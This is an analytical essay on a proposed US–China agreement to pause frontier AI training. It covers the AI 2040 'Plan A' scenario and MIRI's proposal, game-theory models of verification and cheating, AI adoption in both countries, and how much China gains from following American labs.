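In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action called Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at all intellectual work) from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial summary by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains how the two countries would stay level. They would first locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, by the scenario team's estimate, and move them to data centres that the other country could audit. In the early 2030s, American and Chinese companies would train better models under a shared capability ceiling, which both governments would raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the ceiling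 at about the level of the best human experts and spend several years on safety.

A verified pause would turn the American lead into a tie. Astral Codex Ten considers the tie a reason for China to sign, since the scenario assumes China is losing the race.

Whether the tie would hold depends largely on how many chips inspectors miss. An AI Futures Project author told readers that a secret Chinese project in the scenario would have the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculated that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of victory below 10 percent and concludes that China would have no good reason to try.

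One reader disagreed because slowing the United States could be a goal in itself for China. If China signed and cheated, it would benefit from the American slowdown even if its secret project failed. But China would have put almost all its own chips under inspection, so signing for this reason would make sense only if it expected to do worse in an open race.

A shared ceiling on models wouldn't keep the two economies level either. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese one by 100 percent, so after ten years the American economy has grown about nine times as much. Plan A therefore also limits AI-driven growth to special zones that both countries monitor.

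Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are more explicit about the American lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they list among their plan's downsides that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction no matter who builds it, and that even a 10 percent chance of this is too high. They also consider the lead short, estimating that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

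MIRI's agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that advances towards superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation, so Chinese companies could not legally repeat that run or train a larger model to match the American ones. The gap between existing models might therefore last longer than under Plan A, but the United States could no longer use its larger supply of chips to widen it.

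The two plans differ most on how long the pause should last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades if safety research needs that long. The Plan A team worries that the agreement would collapse first. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START and New START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before New START expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous training run might eventually fit on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

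### Whether Plan A burns the American lead

A reader of the scenario asked whether the United States would have "burned our entire lead" by the end of the pause. The reader argued that China would surely refuse to stop at models a year behind the American ones and would demand parity or the right to build up to it. The AI Futures Project author replied that the lead would not be lost in any way that mattered, and that by 2040 technologies such as lie detectors and better data centre monitoring would make both sides very confident that no secret project existed. The author wrote that the objection would hold only if nobody could detect a secret project after it had started.

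This reply explains why the United States might not need a lead as insurance against Chinese cheating, but it doesn't show that the United States would still be ahead if the agreement collapsed and both countries resumed racing. Another reader imagined a pause today at the level of Claude Mythos. In that scenario, China would presumably build its own Mythos, and open research would prevent anyone from gaining a new lead. If the deal then failed, dozens of labs might be able to create superintelligence, whereas before perhaps only Anthropic could.

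Plan A proposes that companies publish their algorithms, partly because they will invest less in finding better ones if competitors can use them immediately. Publication would slow progress, but it would also give Chinese labs methods that American labs now keep secret. The United States might still resume training with more chips than China, though Plan A would put the supply of new chips under joint control.

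A central objection in Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that both countries could fear the same catastrophe and still disagree over who keeps the lead, who sets the capability limits and who may inspect military sites. He argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, and that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. He seems right about the political difficulty, but how much the United States would lose by making these concessions depends on what it expects to happen without a deal.

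### How each country would value a freeze

A country deciding whether to accept a freeze would compare the position it keeps with the position it expects from racing. It would also weigh the danger it avoids and the money it saves against the benefits it loses by waiting for better AI.

Suppose the United States has 60 percent of the two countries' combined power today and China has 40 percent. The United States expects to reach 80 percent by racing, and China expects to reach 48 percent. These forecasts can't both be right, because they add up to 128 percent. Even so, if racing carries no danger, both countries refuse a pause that would freeze their current shares, because each expects to gain more by racing.

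Suppose both countries believe that a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves them with nothing, compared with 5 percent under a freeze. Racing is worth 48 to the United States (60 percent of 80) and about 29 to China (60 percent of 48). A freeze is worth 57 to the United States and 38 to China, so both accept it, even though each still thinks it would gain ground in a race.

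| Invented example | United States: freeze or race | China: freeze or race |
|---|---|---|
| No danger, freeze keeps 60–40 | 60 or 80: refuses | 40 or 48: refuses |
| Shared fear, freeze keeps 60–40 | 57 or 48: accepts | 38 or 28.8: accepts |
| Shared fear, deal creates a 50–50 tie | 47.5 or 48: refuses | 47.5 or 28.8: accepts |

A country that expects to gain more from racing must see more danger in it before it will stop. In the 60–40 case, China accepts a pause once it puts the danger of racing above about 21 percent, while the United States needs about 29 percent. The last row helps explain Friedman's objection, because a tie raises the American threshold to about 41 percent and lowers China's to just over 1 percent.

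Both countries also have to fear racing enough to prefer a pause. If the United States still puts the danger of racing at 40 percent but China puts it at only 10 percent, racing is worth about 43 to China and a 60–40 freeze is worth 38. China would then refuse the pause, however much the United States fears racing.

Fear of extreme AI risks shows some signs of becoming more widely shared. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for these risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. Carnegie concludes that recognition of the risks "is no longer one-sided". But it favours narrow talks about them and considers a grand bargain to end AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and both governments' public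 statements since then suggest that this hasn't changed.

Leaders might also value a freeze differently from the people they govern. A reader of the Plan A scenario argued that the deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduce the power of Xi and his inner circle. Another reader replied that the circle's alternative was to lose the race to the United States, after which they could lose their power or their lives. This assumes that Chinese leaders expect to lose the race. If they expect to catch up, as many Chinese analysts do, they have less reason to give up power at home for a deal.

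Even if both countries prefer a freeze to a race, each might do better by advancing secretly while the other waits. Lowering the capability limit would not remove that temptation, because a country could gain an advantage by exceeding the lower limit too. A pause therefore needs some way to make cheating unattractive.

### Li Gan's agreement game

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper from November, Texas A&M University economist Li Gan (2026) models mathematically when two rivals would agree to a pause and keep to it. In his model, both countries stop capability research and any new uses of AI that raise capabilities, but they continue safety research and keep adding compute.

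In the model, each country chooses whether to pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control over the resulting technology is worth another 4. If both make the same choice, they share control equally, so survival and control together are worth 3 to each. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of countries that advance.

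| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Value if no catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances while its rival waits | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while its rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The payoff from cooperating, for instance, is 90 percent of 3, minus 0.2, or 2.5. Each country gets 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, with 0.9 from lower danger and 0.6 from lower costs.

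Without monitoring, though, both countries race, in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0, when each would have had 2.5 if both had paused.

Gan then adds monitoring that can detect a secret advance. If detection comes in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because that country gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from continuing to wait. If detection comes too late, the cheater gets the full 3.2.

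The response window is how long a country has to detect and answer a secret advance before it loses its position. When the follower is the one advancing, Gan sets the window at the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart.

Cooperation has to pass two tests, the first of which is whether the risk of getting caught deters cheating. A country that cheats gains 0.7 over cooperation if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if the other side catches it in time (1.0 instead of 2.5). Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 percent.

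In the model, discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. Over a response window of *w* months, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This reaches 32 percent when *m* times *w* is 0.383, so a shorter window requires a higher rate. With a 12-month window, monitors need a rate of 0.0319 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

This level of monitoring would let about 68 percent of attempted breakouts succeed. It would deter a country that weighs the expected payoffs as Gan assumes, but a government that wanted a high chance of stopping every breakout would need much stronger monitoring.

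The second test is whether both countries would participate, since neither will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 times the monthly discovery rate. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5 divided by 27, or 0.0556 a month.

Both tests can be met at once only if the response window is at least 6.89 months (0.383 divided by 0.0556), which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating would exceed the value of the pause.

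### Why the time runs out

At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind. It needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and this knowledge spillover fades as the gap closes. Twelve months is well above the critical window, so an agreement can begin.

If both countries comply, the capability gap stays the same. But they continue to install chips, and in Gan's model each country's compute quadruples every year. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so if the follower breaks the agreement after a year, it starts from the same capability as before but does its own research twice as fast.

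The catch-up time therefore falls to 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 months after two. It doesn't halve each year, because extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not the spillover from the leader.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Average discovery rate needed | Payoff after monitoring costs | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | One every 31 months | 1.64 | Yes |
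| 6 | 10.25 | One every 27 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | One every 22 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | One every 19 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | One every 15 months | 0.70 | No |

At month 18, each country would still get slightly more from cooperating than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Cooperation can hold until month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months. At month 24, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would leave each country with only 0.70, so neither would accept it.

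A monitoring system that works at first can also become too slow. If inspectors need ten months to discover a secret programme, they would catch a breakout that began at the start of the pause, because it would take 12 months to succeed. The same breakout begun a year later would succeed in 8.61 months, before inspectors discovered it, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models had not changed.

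Plan A's pause runs for five years, from 2035 to 2040, much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. Gan and the AI Futures Project measure different things, so his figure doesn't directly contradict its estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade. In Gan's model, the follower secretly runs its normal programme with steadily growing compute and succeeds once it passes the leader's frozen models. The AI Futures Project assumes that inspectors have found nearly all the chips and estimates how long a cheater would need to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. How long a pause could last therefore depends heavily on how much compute a cheater could use undetected.

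### Closer rivals and unequal stakes

The agreement is harder to sustain when the follower depends less on the leader. In the main example, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from spillover. Gan also considers followers that are still six months behind but do more of their own research. If spillover supplies 61 percent of the follower's initial progress, it catches up in 9.1 months and cooperation lasts until month 8.0. At 41 percent, it catches up in 7.6 months and cooperation lasts until month 2.5. A follower that keeps pace entirely through its own work catches up in only 6.0 months, so an agreement can't begin.

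These results may be more relevant to China than the main example. The follower in Gan's main example does its own research at a pace that would require only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. By the Institute for Progress's 16-to-1 estimate, China would have about 6 percent. In Gan's model, a follower with that much compute does its own research about a quarter as fast as the leader, which is close to the case in which cooperation ends at month 8.0. The comparison is rough because it assumes that both countries use their compute equally well and devote the same share to research.

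If the follower had as much compute as the leader but remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

Countries with equally capable models have no gap to close, so a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. Gan then asks how large a lead the cheater would need to make it impossible for the other country to recover. If a lead equal to the first six months of full-speed progress is enough, cooperation can't begin. If the cheater needs 12 months' worth, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it needs 18 months' worth, until month 22.8. Plan A would bring the two countries close to parity, because they would have reached the same ceiling before the pause began.

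The last date for cooperation also depends on how a race would divide power. The main example gives each country half of the control, but a leader with a head start would probably win more. If the leader would win 55 percent, the follower's race payoff falls from 1.0 to 0.88 and its cooperation payoff from 2.5 to 2.32, while the payoff from a successful breakout stays at 3.2. The follower then has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from cheating. The critical window rises to 8.94 months, and the last date for cooperation falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader would win 60 percent, cooperation ends at month 2.9.

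If the leader would win only 45 percent, cooperation can last until month 25.7. The follower has the shorter response window after the pause begins, so giving it more to lose makes the agreement more stable. The United States therefore has a reason to consider terms that leave China better off than a simple freeze would, though it would have to weigh the longer pause against the power it gave up.

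### How far to trust the dates

Gan's dates illustrate how an agreement could weaken, but they don't predict how long a real one would last. He chose the payoffs himself and says he had no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. Several of the other inputs, including the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, are judgments by the AI Futures Project. His model can therefore test whether Plan A is consistent under certain assumptions, but it can't independently confirm those assumptions. He also used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output.

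How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the inputs. Doubling the cost of monitoring prevents cooperation from starting, while halving it lets cooperation last until month 31.8. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

The main example also assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader throughout the pause. But the leader accumulates chips too, so its breakouts should get faster. When Gan lets the follower's response time shrink, and assumes that 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation ends at month 12.4. An agreement could then fail because China no longer had time to respond to American cheating, a possibility that American discussions of a pause rarely consider.

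It is also unclear how much the follower would gain by passing the leader's frozen models. Suppose the follower starts a secret programme on the first day of a 36-month pause, and the leader waits until the end to restart. The follower passes the frozen models, but in Gan's calibration the leader is still first to reach the final milestone of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead, and its own research is much slower than the leader's. The breakout would therefore benefit the follower only if a temporary lead was valuable in itself, for instance for military use. If all that matters is reaching the final milestone first, the 18.9-month limit would not apply in this example.

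Some simplifications make cooperation look easier than it might be. The model assumes that monitors never raise false alarms and that the only drawback of inspections is the resources they use. A real government would also worry about exposing military secrets. Even when cooperation can hold, mutual racing is also stable, so the model shows that an agreement is possible, but not that the two countries would reach one. On the other hand, Gan models only one round of decisions at a time, whereas in a real agreement with regular renewals, a country might comply to protect the benefits of future cooperation.

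Fear of catastrophe gives both countries a reason to sign an agreement, but it can also weaken the agreement. Gan's simulations of AI development put the danger of an immediate race at 80 percent, twice the figure in his game. If the leading country believed this, it would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research during the pause, racing would be safe enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a version with a much lower danger, about 28 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation ends at month 0.1.

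## The case that adoption of existing AI matters more than frontier training

Some researchers think a country gains more power by using a technology widely than by owning the best version of it, though the debate so far has mostly been about whose models are better. If these researchers are right, the main contest between the United States and China would continue during a mutual pause, because companies, hospitals and armies would keep finding uses for the models they already had.

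### Why wide use could matter more than invention

The best-known version of this argument comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studied past industrial revolutions. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), he treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads into many industries, and delivers its full benefits only when those industries make changes of their own. Electricity, for example, raised productivity partly because factories reorganised around it.

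Ding's main historical example is the United States between 1870 and 1914. He argues that the country rose because almost every branch of its industry adopted machine tools, not because it dominated the period's great inventions in electricity and chemicals. In his account, this widespread adoption helped the United States grow faster than Britain and Germany.

These gains come slowly. In an interview reprinted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said that electrification took four decades after the first electric dynamo to raise American productivity. He therefore sees the AI contest as a marathon. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he contrasts this with a common view among American security officials that the countries are sprinting towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and will finish within a few years. Over decades, a two-year training halt would be a short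 interruption, and a country that used it to spread AI through its economy could gain more than one that kept a slightly better model.

People who accept this argument disagree about which country is ahead. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) claims that China "may already be years ahead" in putting AI to work in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. More than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate, and most businesses get AI through the cloud. China also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and its censorship and data rules made adoption harder. But several of Ding's figures predate ChatGPT, so they are a better guide to the obstacles China started with than to its current use of AI.

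### China's AI Plus programme

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published an official plan for AI adoption called "AI Plus" in August 2025, covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and society by 2035. A related plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark companies.

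The percentages are easier to reach than they look. The State Council counts AI-equipped phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables as smart devices. China could get much of the way to 70 percent as people replaced their old phones, even if its factories and hospitals hardly changed how they worked.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many industries, not to reach AGI. But Chan adds in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, there is little public evidence that Beijing regards an American AGI breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term.

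If that is right, a training halt would interrupt less of what Beijing wants from AI than of what Washington wants. Beijing would also have less reason to sign, since a government that doesn't fear losing a race to AGI has less to gain by stopping it. But besides adoption, AI Plus also supports research on new model designs, domestic chips and very large computing clusters, so Beijing has not chosen wide use instead of better models.

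In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer expects that China's plan could produce huge growth but also accelerate social unrest. A government worried about unrest might slow adoption despite its adoption targets.

### Which country uses AI more

The US Census Bureau's business survey put the share of American firms using AI at 18 percent in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026. Private surveys of organisations give much higher figures, probably in part because the Census survey includes many small firms. Comparing the Census figure with a private Chinese survey would therefore make China look far ahead without good evidence.

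The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collected several measures that cover both countries. Its *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in adoption.

| Measure | United States | China | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, July 2024) | 65% | 83% | How much they use it; slightly more American organisations had fully implemented it |
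| Organisations using AI (McKinsey, March 2025) | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | Differences between countries within each region |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 26.3% | 15.4% | What they use it for, and some use in China |
| Factory robots in operation (2024) | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | Whether the robots use modern AI |

Microsoft's estimate shows the largest American lead, but it relies partly on data from Windows computers. Microsoft adjusts for devices that don't run Windows, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, which makes the Chinese figure less certain.

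The United States has a higher rate of AI adoption, but China has more users. Using Microsoft's rates, CSIS calculates that there are about 58 million users in the United States and 150 million in China. Output per worker probably depends more on the adoption rate, while the number of users may matter more for gathering data and supporting a large domestic market.

China's lead in robots is the clearest difference between the countries, though many factory robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI. China also has far more factory workers, so its lead per worker is smaller than five to one. Robots could still become more important during a pause, because the models that control them are usually much smaller than the leading language models, and a threshold pause might not stop companies from training those models. Chan thinks American companies lead in self-driving cars and have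 some of the best robot models, but may struggle to match China in making the machines.

### What OpenRouter's figures measure

In more recent data from OpenRouter, American models' share of tokens fell from about 70 to 30 percent in a year, The Brussels Times reported. Chinese models took a lasting lead around 19 March 2026, according to the French business site JDN. Free Chinese models explain little of that lead, because they account for only about 10 percent of traffic, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*.

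American models' share of tokens on the platform fell from 70 percent to 30 percent, but their use grew almost eightfold. JDN reports that the platform's total rose from about 21 trillion tokens a month in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion 11 months later, so the American portion rose from about 15 trillion to about 114 trillion.

Revenue per token varies widely between AI companies. Minevich (2026), in *The AI 'death zone' is here*, reports that Anthropic handles only about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but receives roughly half of the spending. That is about seven times as much per token as the other companies earn on average. OpenRouter's own revenue per token has fallen by about 60 percent since March as cheap models have spread, according to Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. A country's models could therefore dominate the traffic but bring in little money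 for research or chips.

OpenRouter misses companies' own services, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Most use of ChatGPT, for example, doesn't appear. A single model can also move the totals. In the week to 22 November, one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 65 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens.

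The biggest problem with using OpenRouter's shares to assess Ding's argument is that they show who made the models, not which country benefits from using them. Minevich reports that Chinese models processed 58 percent of the tokens American firms used on the platform in mid-July. When Airbnb runs its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen, the American economy gets the productivity gain. CSIS similarly attributes part of America's success in adoption to Chinese models. The fall from 70 to 30 percent is bad news for American AI companies, but it may mean that American firms are adopting AI faster because it has become cheaper.

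### Moving chips from training to customers

A training halt would free compute for serving customers. In Gan's model, a leading lab working at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, including training, and 5 percent for safety research, leaving 45 percent for customers. If all the capability research compute went to customers, they would get 95 percent, about 2.1 times as much.

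Gan's split is an illustration, and the real increase could be larger. His companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), cites an Epoch AI analysis titled "Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments". If a company used 70 percent of its compute for capability research and 25 percent to serve customers, shifting the research share to customers would multiply its service capacity by 3.8.

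Even a 2.1-fold increase in service capacity is modest, because Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a lab would reach the same capacity in about six and a half months without a pause. A halt would keep each country's capacity about six and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

The 2.1-fold increase would also depend on the terms of the pause. Under a threshold pause, labs could use the freed chips for smaller experiments and leave customers with little extra. A research pause would free nearly all of those chips for customers. A broad pause, like the one in Gan's model, would free them too but might restrict some of their most valuable uses, so customers might not get the full benefit of the increase.

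If labs in both countries used Gan's split, the shift would more than double service capacity on both sides and leave the ratio between them unchanged, but the American gain would be much larger in absolute terms. If American labs have 16 units of compute and Chinese labs have one, as the Institute for Progress estimates, American service capacity would rise by eight units, from 7.2 to 15.2, and Chinese capacity by half a unit, from 0.45 to 0.95.

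Those eight units are worth more only if customers have enough valuable work for them. Companies usually serve the most valuable uses first, so the last American unit might do much less good than the first extra Chinese one. If every doubling of capacity were worth the same, the two countries would gain equally, despite the difference in units.

Evidence on demand is mixed. Goldman Sachs predicts that AI agents will increase token use 24-fold by 2030 and worsen a chip shortage in the meantime, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*. But to control costs, Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta have capped their employees' use of AI or pushed them towards cheaper models. This suggests that they would use more AI if extra capacity made it cheaper.

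Electricity would not prevent the initial shift, because the chips used for training already have power. It could limit later growth in the United States, since Chan cites a forecast that electricity demand from data centres there will more than double between 2024 and 2030. A shortage of chips may not be the only obstacle to adoption in China, since War on the Rocks mentions reports that many AI data centres there are unused. Chinese developers can also reach customers without serving them from China, because foreign cloud companies can run the developers' open-weight models on American chips.

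### Where a small lead could matter more

Ding limits his claims to the economy. In testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023) said that his analysis had "less bearing on other channels" through which AI could affect national security.

Cyber operations are probably the most important exception. If only one country's model can find a flaw in widely used software, that country may be able to enter networks that its rival cannot, however many people in the rival country use AI at work. A pause would preserve this advantage for the leader. Wide adoption would still help with defence, because organisations could run many copies of an older model to find and repair ordinary flaws, but it might not protect them from a flaw that only the best model can find.

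A small lead could also matter in automated research, where a better model helps build the next one. A research pause would ban this use, so the lead would matter mainly if the leader cheated or after training resumed. Under a threshold pause, labs could keep using their best models to look for better methods, and the leader might benefit from its lead throughout the pause.

Ordinary customers also value better models. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter spending suggests that they will pay several times the price of a cheap alternative for some work. They may be paying partly for reliability and reputation, but if much of the premium is for the model's ability, wide use of a weaker model isn't a full substitute for access to the best one.

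### How far fixed models could spread

Ding's argument is hard to apply to a pause because he defines a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving as it spreads, and a pause would stop much of the improvement in AI. Companies could still redesign their work around existing models, but they might eventually run out of tasks that those models do well.

Ding cites a 2023 report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, which found that many Chinese companies did not really use large models, partly because the models performed poorly on specific industrial tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, but a company with this problem needs a better model more than extra capacity to run the old one.

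The United States still has plenty of room to increase the number of people who use AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026, which ranked the country 21st, compared with 70.1 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates.

A long pause could favour China on this measure. The United States has the higher rate of use, but if the two rates eventually became equal, China would have about 4.4 times as many users, up from 2.6 times in the November 2025 estimate. The United States would then need to get more out of each user, for example through better software or more compute per worker.

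### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Researchers could test the adoption argument by following companies that use the same model for several years. If the companies continued to get more out of it as they retrained staff and reorganised their work, the United States and China would still have a great deal to compete over during a pause. If the gains levelled off after a few months and rose again only when the companies switched to a newer model, frontier training would matter more than supporters of the argument think.

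For cyber operations, testers could give an older model many times more compute than a newer one and compare their performance. If the older model matched the newer one, a large stock of chips could make up for a small gap in ability. If it still failed at any affordable cost, the better model would be worth more than wide use of the weaker one.

To compare the two countries, researchers would have to ask American and Chinese firms the same questions over several years and check whether the heaviest users of AI became more productive. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, those productivity figures would arrive too late for governments deciding on a pause of a year or two.

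## How much China gains by following American work

Chinese labs learn from American ones, so some of China's progress depends on continued American progress. The larger that share is, the more a halt in American training would slow China, even if China kept training. In a mutual pause, the main uncertainty is whether Chinese labs could still use American work to catch up with existing American models.

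Most of the estimates assume a one-sided American slowdown, in which Chinese labs remain free to train on what they learn.

### How knowledge reaches Chinese labs

Distillation is only one part of how China follows American work. ChinaTalk compares the whole process to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader.

Ideas travel through papers, blog posts, job changes and gossip. Sometimes a lab gains a lot just by learning that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several labs also built reasoning models after OpenAI released the first one, o1.

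Labs can build directly on open-weight models by downloading the finished parameters and training them further. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so they mostly help weaker Chinese labs catch up with the best Chinese ones. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint US-UK government assessment put one of the strongest, Moonshot's Kimi K3, about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. Weaker labs may gain less from open-weight models in future, since Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

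When a Chinese lab distills an American model, the American company's chips produce the training data, so the lab can use more of its own scarce compute for other work. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that once one Chinese developer has gained an ability this way, others can distill it from that developer's model. American companies might therefore gain little by blocking most Chinese labs if one still got through.

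Labs also buy datasets and training environments, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. Frontier labs pay a premium for the newest ones, and vendors often sell them more widely and cheaply months later. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* attributes part of the Chinese lag to this delay. A lab that has to wait for an exclusive deal to end can be months behind even if its research is just as good.

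Theft of a model's parameters would transfer far more than any of these. IFP believes that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal parameters and that AI companies cannot prevent it. Distillation also differs from theft in law. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat unauthorised distillation by competitors as a breach of their terms of service. LawAI considers "theft" an inaccurate description of distillation. A pause agreement that banned the theft of models might therefore not cover it.

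American labs also learn some things from Chinese work. The American lab Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. ChinaTalk acknowledges that American labs have learned from Chinese advances in efficiency, but argues that American innovations far outnumber them.

### Estimates of what following is worth

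IFP estimated the value of distillation by comparing the United States' expected lead with its actual lead. It started with an expected lead of 13 months, based on a 16-fold advantage in compute. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months on average.

Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, IFP then estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead. Subtracting this from 13 months leaves 6.5 months, which matches the lag that 80,000 Hours gives for the best Chinese models. IFP made the calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to a secondhand account by Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*.

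The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimates of each country's compute are uncertain and labs differ in how much of it they use for training. ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation "scarce". Some of the 6.5 months could also come from other advantages, such as cheaper training data or more efficient Chinese methods, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs are more efficient overall, since they have fewer chips for experiments.

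IFP's report on automated AI research gives somewhat different numbers. It puts the American compute advantage at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months, and it cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven more, for a total of about 15 months. If each doubling of compute added as many months to the lead as in the other estimate, a tenfold advantage would produce a lead of only about 11 months. The two compute ratios may not measure quite the same thing, but a four-month difference is large when the current lead is only six to eight months.

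ChinaTalk reaches its estimate of 13 to 14 months by adding what China gains from all forms of following to Epoch AI's average lag of seven months. It suspects that this gain is slightly more than the 6.5 months IFP attributes to distillation. Including ChinaTalk's extra two months for unreleased American models would raise the total to about 16 months.

| Estimate | Lag now | Lag without copying or following | What it removes |
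|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, from a 16-fold compute advantage | 6.5 months | 13 months | Distillation |
| IFP, report on automated research | 8 months | 15 months | Distillation |
| Saif Khan, Centre for Technology & Statecraft | 3 to 6 months | Almost double | Distillation |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months | All forms of following |

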